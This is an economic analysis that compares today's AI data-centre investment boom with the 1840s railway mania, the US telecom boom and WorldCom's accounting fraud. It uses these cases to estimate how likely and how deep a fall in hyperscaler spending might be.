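Spending lagged because investors bought railway shares in instalments. Someone might pay £1 for a £20 share and owe the other £19, which the directors would "call" as construction went on. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) finds that during the boom investors had paid on average less than 10% of what they owed. Almost 200 new railways were on the stock market at the peak, but the deposits would have covered the full cost of only about 20.

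Today's purchase commitments could have a similar effect, because a company that loses confidence still has to pay for what it has ordered. But in October 1848 several leading railway companies announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of railway during the mania, and companies had built only about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Annual investment fell 70% in the three years after 1847.

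Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, the historian William Quinn told Harford (2025) that a bubble's collapse does limited damage when banks have stayed out of it, as they did in the 1840s.

### What railway accounts gave away

Promoters told investors that new railway lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Construction cost 50–100% more than that, and the new lines mostly earned £1,000–1,500 a mile each year. Annual revenue, before operating costs, was therefore about 2.5–5% of the construction cost instead of 10%.

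Some companies hid this for a while. A railway with 250 miles open might count the profit from all of them but pay dividends only on the capital raised for 150, because shares issued for a new branch received no dividends until the whole branch opened. If every mile was equally profitable, a true return of 3% would look like 5%. The closest equivalent today would be to delay depreciating assets already in use, but US rules require a company to start depreciating an asset once it is ready for use.

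Historians disagree about how much the accounting mattered. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) discusses Bryer's theory that wealthy Londoners used misleading accounts to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces. Odlyzko thinks the losses came from building too many expensive lines with too little traffic, and that accounting fraud only delayed the bad news.

He has good evidence for this. By the early 1850s hardly any new capital was coming in, yet the main railway companies were still paying dividends, though these were smaller. This contradicts the pamphleteer Arthur Smith, who claimed in 1848 that railways made no profit at all and paid dividends out of new investors' money.

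Railway revenue per mile was a better warning than anything in the disputed accounts. It fell 15% between 1845 and 1847, while spending was still rising, and the government had been collecting the figures needed to calculate it since 1843. The equivalent measure for AI is the price of renting a given chip, which has risen since late 2025.

The railways themselves stayed in use. Revenue per mile passed its 1845 level again in 1856, when the network was more than three times as long. Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway by around 1920. But Quinn argues that funding the network through a bubble left it badly designed, with problems that persist today.

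### US telecoms, 1996 to 2002

In 1996 Congress opened local phone markets to competition, and new companies rushed to build networks. Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, reports that publicly traded telecom companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or from about 0.6% of US GDP to 1.2%. By 2002 their spending had fallen 60%, to $49 billion.

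The telecom industry borrowed much of the money, accumulating over $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006). Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent money to their customers, so they lost both sales and loan repayments when those customers failed.

The companies were building for traffic that never came. In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper repeated an estimate from UUNET, WorldCom's internet business, that traffic doubled every 100 days, as Odlyzko (2010) recalls in *off-topic*, a discussion on a network engineers' mailing list. That rate is equivalent to growing by a factor of about 12.5 a year. Traffic actually grew by a factor of about 2 a year, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. After three years, a forecast based on the faster rate would be about 250 times too high.

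The claim had some basis, because traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but people kept quoting the rate after growth had slowed. Its meaning also changed as it spread. Odlyzko explains in the same discussion that UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, so people who cited the figure as evidence of demand were mostly citing a supplier's building plans.

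Forecasters of AI could make the same mistake by treating a hyperscaler's orders as proof that customers will want the computing power.

### Dark fibre

Between 1996 and 2000, US fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles to 320,000. Twenty long-haul companies served Chicago, up from about five in 1990. Each expected to win by finishing its network before the others.

A widely quoted estimate is that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use in 2002, which makes the waste look worse than it was. As Doms explains, digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to it, so a sensible company lays many more strands than it needs at first. The duplicate routes were a bigger waste than the unused strands.

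Better equipment also delayed the need for the spare fibre. If traffic had doubled every year and each strand's capacity had stayed the same, the share of fibre in use would have grown from 2.7% to 100% in a little over five years. But the capacity of the best equipment was rising by about 60% a year. If companies had upgraded at that pace, the number of strands they needed would have grown by only 25% a year, and filling the network would have taken about 16 years.

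The wider technology market recovered much sooner. US businesses spent 23% less on computers in 2001, but prices fell so fast that the quantity they bought, adjusted for quality, dropped by less than 4%. In 2002 they spent 8% more and bought 23% more by the same measure. This is the best historical evidence for expecting computing power to hold up better than spending in a slump. That pattern depends on falling prices, however, and a memory shortage has recently pushed server prices up.

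### WorldCom's capital spending

WorldCom paid other phone companies to carry its customers' calls and data. These "line costs" were an ordinary running expense, but WorldCom recorded $3.055 billion of them as capital spending in 2001 and another $797 million in the first quarter of 2002, according to the SEC's *Complaint*. The 2001 amount was about 17% of that year's line costs, judging by figures in the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*.

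Suppose a company pays $600 million in line costs. Properly recorded as an expense, they reduce that year's profit by $600 million. If the company instead records them as an asset with a ten-year life, they reduce profit by only $60 million a year. Its reported cash from operations and capital spending both rise by $600 million, so free cash flow is unchanged.

The fraud therefore inflated capital spending, the figure forecasters now use to estimate computing power. Anyone who took WorldCom's reported capital spending for 2001 at face value would have counted over $3 billion of equipment that didn't exist. Overstating how long servers last doesn't cause this error, because it changes reported profit but not capital spending.

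Outsiders had little chance of spotting this in the published accounts. WorldCom's internal auditor, Cynthia Cooper, found the transfers in May 2002 while examining capital spending, according to a company statement filed with the SEC. WorldCom also improperly released reserves to reduce its reported costs. Altogether, it overstated its income by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*.

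WorldCom's accounts made the telecom boom look more profitable than it was, but the industry's spending began to fall more than a year before the scandal broke. A forecaster who waited for a scandal would have missed the start of the decline.

### The hyperscalers' own pauses

Meta's capital spending fell 12%, from $32.0 billion in 2022 to $28.1 billion in 2023. At its 2022 peak, the spending was only about 0.1% of US GDP, and advertising funded nearly all of it.

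There were public warning signs before Meta cancelled several data-centre projects and switched to a design that could hold more AI hardware. In 2022 its revenue fell slightly, its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, and its third-quarter free cash flow shrank to $173 million.

Meta's computing power probably kept growing. The average original cost of its servers and network equipment was about a third higher in 2023 than in 2022. Much of the spending cut was to construction, and Meta was still receiving far more equipment than it retired. By 2024 its capital spending had reached a new high.

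Amazon made a larger cut, reducing its cash spending on property and equipment from $63.6 billion in 2022 to $52.7 billion in 2023, mainly because it had built too many warehouses during the pandemic. Alphabet's spending fell from $25.1 billion in 2018 to $23.5 billion in 2019, but the 2018 figure included a $2.4 billion building in Manhattan. Without that purchase, it would have risen slightly.

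These episodes show that hyperscalers can change course within months. They are poor evidence of how long a pause would last today, because the AI boom ended the 2023 pause. Free cash flow also looks like an unreliable trigger for spending cuts. Meta cut back when its free cash flow was close to zero, but Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 and still plan to spend more.

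### How large the present boom is

Spending on computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI. Epoch AI estimates the AI portion by counting only computer purchases above their 2015–2022 trend, then adding spending on data-centre construction and networking equipment. The computer figure may include some equipment unrelated to AI, and the networking figure is a rough estimate from market research.

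Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent nearly 60% more in the third quarter than in the first. If the AI part grew at the same rate, the total is now approaching 2% of GDP.

| | British railways | US telecoms | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak year | 1847 | 2000 | 2022 |
| Peak spending as a share of GDP | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Main source of money | Individuals, in instalments | Debt and share sales | Advertising |
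| Largest fall | 70% in three years | 60% in two years | 12% in one year |
| Spending three years after the peak | 70% lower | about 55% lower | 125% higher |

AI is therefore already larger than the telecom boom on this measure, but much smaller than the railway mania. The United States would have to invest roughly $2.3 trillion a year to match Britain's 7.3%. But the comparison with telecoms depends on which investment one counts. US businesses invested a total of $402 billion in computers, software and communications equipment in 2000, or almost 4% of GDP.

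A boom's size also doesn't determine how badly it ends. Relative to the economy, telecom spending peaked at only a sixth of the level railway spending reached, but it then fell by almost as large a percentage, and faster.

### Whether the computing power would outlast a bust

Optimists argue that investors can lose money on useful infrastructure that everybody else then gets cheaply. Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. On this view, an AI bust would leave plenty of cheap computing power for others to use.

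Chips are a weak point in this argument. Better electronics let fibre already in the ground carry more data, whereas better chips make old chips less worth the electricity they use. A fibre network could sit unused for ten years and still find customers, but an AI chip left idle for four years has probably lost most of its useful life.

But much of what the hyperscalers are buying would last. About 35% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres, and the rest to servers and networking equipment. Suppose a company spends $100 in those proportions and then stops. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, replacing the $65 of equipment after four years would cost about $23. The buildings and power connections would have lost much less of their value. About half of the investment would remain, at least by replacement cost.

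Those buildings could also speed up the next boom. A power connection can take years to arrange, so a company that already had one could install new chips as soon as it could buy them, though some sites would need new cooling first.

The usefulness of assets left over from a boom depends mostly on how soon demand returns. Chips bought in 2026 would still be worth running after a two-year slump, but if the slump lasted six years, their owners would mainly be left with buildings and power.

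### Richer buyers and full data centres

Two differences from the telecom boom make a sudden collapse less likely. The four largest hyperscalers have profitable businesses outside AI, while many telecom start-ups had little except borrowed money. They are also borrowing more now, but could pay for a large part of their current spending without new loans.

Today's capacity is also in use, whereas most telecom fibre was unused. AWS can't meet all of its customers' demand, and even the ageing A100s were 90% occupied in September. This is strong evidence that companies haven't overbuilt yet. It is weaker evidence about whether they will have overbuilt by 2028, because today's customers include AI developers that depend on investors, and the computing power installed by then may be several times as large.

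Railways were busy at first too. Revenue per mile was higher in 1845 than in 1844, and the excess capacity became obvious only as the new lines opened. Most of the AI capacity that companies have ordered has not opened yet.

Odlyzko is unimpressed by comparisons between AI and the railways. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. That makes demand for AI harder to predict, and forecasts could be too low as well as too high. Investors in 1845 could have estimated traffic from the railways already running, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents that improve every few months.

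### Formal tests for a bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews several ways economists look for a bubble in asset prices and proposes combining them for AI.

The most direct method compares a price with an estimate of what the asset is worth:

excess = log(price) − log(estimated value)

Estimates of what a share is worth are unreliable because a small change in expected growth changes them a lot. If investors require a 10% return and expect cash payments to grow by 5% a year forever, a share is worth 20 times next year's payment. If they expect growth of 6.7%, it is worth 30 times. A share that looks 50% too expensive at 5% growth is therefore fairly priced at 6.7%, and nobody can forecast growth in AI profits to within two percentage points.

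Other tests avoid the problem by looking only at how prices move. One family, known as SADF and GSADF, fits an equation like this to many different stretches of a price series:

change in price = a + b × previous price + random error

If b is zero, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If b is clearly positive, each rise tends to make the next one larger, and the test flags the period as explosive. SADF keeps the start date fixed and extends the end date. GSADF varies both dates, so it is better at finding several episodes in one series. A third method, LPPL, tests for growth that is faster than exponential, with swings that get closer together as a possible crash approaches.

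Such tests can detect explosive prices but can't show that they are irrational. Nvidia's share price could rise explosively because its profits did. Wang and Chen conclude from existing evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as private AI developers and speculative data-centre projects. They consider the largest public infrastructure companies better supported by revenue.

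They also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower average returns. Some industries that look like bubbles keep rising by enough to make up for the ones that crash.

Researchers still disagree about whether the railway boom of the 1840s was irrational. Odlyzko calls it a collective hallucination. Campbell calculates that the dividends investors expected from new railways weren't exceptionally high, and that paying for shares by instalments explains much of the dramatic gains and losses.

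When forecasting computing power, timing is a bigger problem than defining a bubble. A perfect bubble test in 1845 would have identified the peak in railway shares, but construction peaked two years later, after investment had tripled.

### What base rate to use

The railway mania of the 1830s is another case. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Spending still fell by 56%, from £11.0 million in 1839 to £4.8 million in 1843. Capital spending can fall sharply without the technology failing, simply because companies have finished what they set out to build.

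A third railway mania, in the 1860s, added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). Odlyzko told Harford that the 1860s mania was a disaster for investors. But one of the three manias paid off, which is a reason not to assume that every investment mania ends in losses.

Three of these booms, the railways of the 1830s and 1840s and US telecoms, have spending figures good enough for a crude estimate of how often spending falls. Counting from 1835, 1844 and 1995 respectively, spending rose in 12 of 15 yearly changes and fell in three, once at the end of each boom. This assumes that telecom spending grew every year before its fall. The resulting rate is 20% a year, but with so few cases the 95% range runs from about 4% to 48%.

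The true rate is probably lower than 20%, because historians study manias for their dramatic endings and pay much less attention to investment that grew quickly and then levelled off. The three cases also aren't fully independent, since investors in the 1840s were trying to repeat the success of the 1830s.

A forecaster could reasonably start with about a 15% chance that hyperscaler spending falls in any given year, then go lower for 2027 because large payments are already due that year. There is less reason to go below 15% for 2028. These estimates are judgements based on very little data, and a sustained fall in chip rents should change them quickly.

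The earlier booms are more useful for estimating how far spending might fall. In all three, spending fell by more than half within four years, so a forecast whose worst case is flat spending is too optimistic. Even if spending fell 70% in 2027, the world would end that year with more AI computing power than it started with, because few of the chips companies have bought are old enough to retire.
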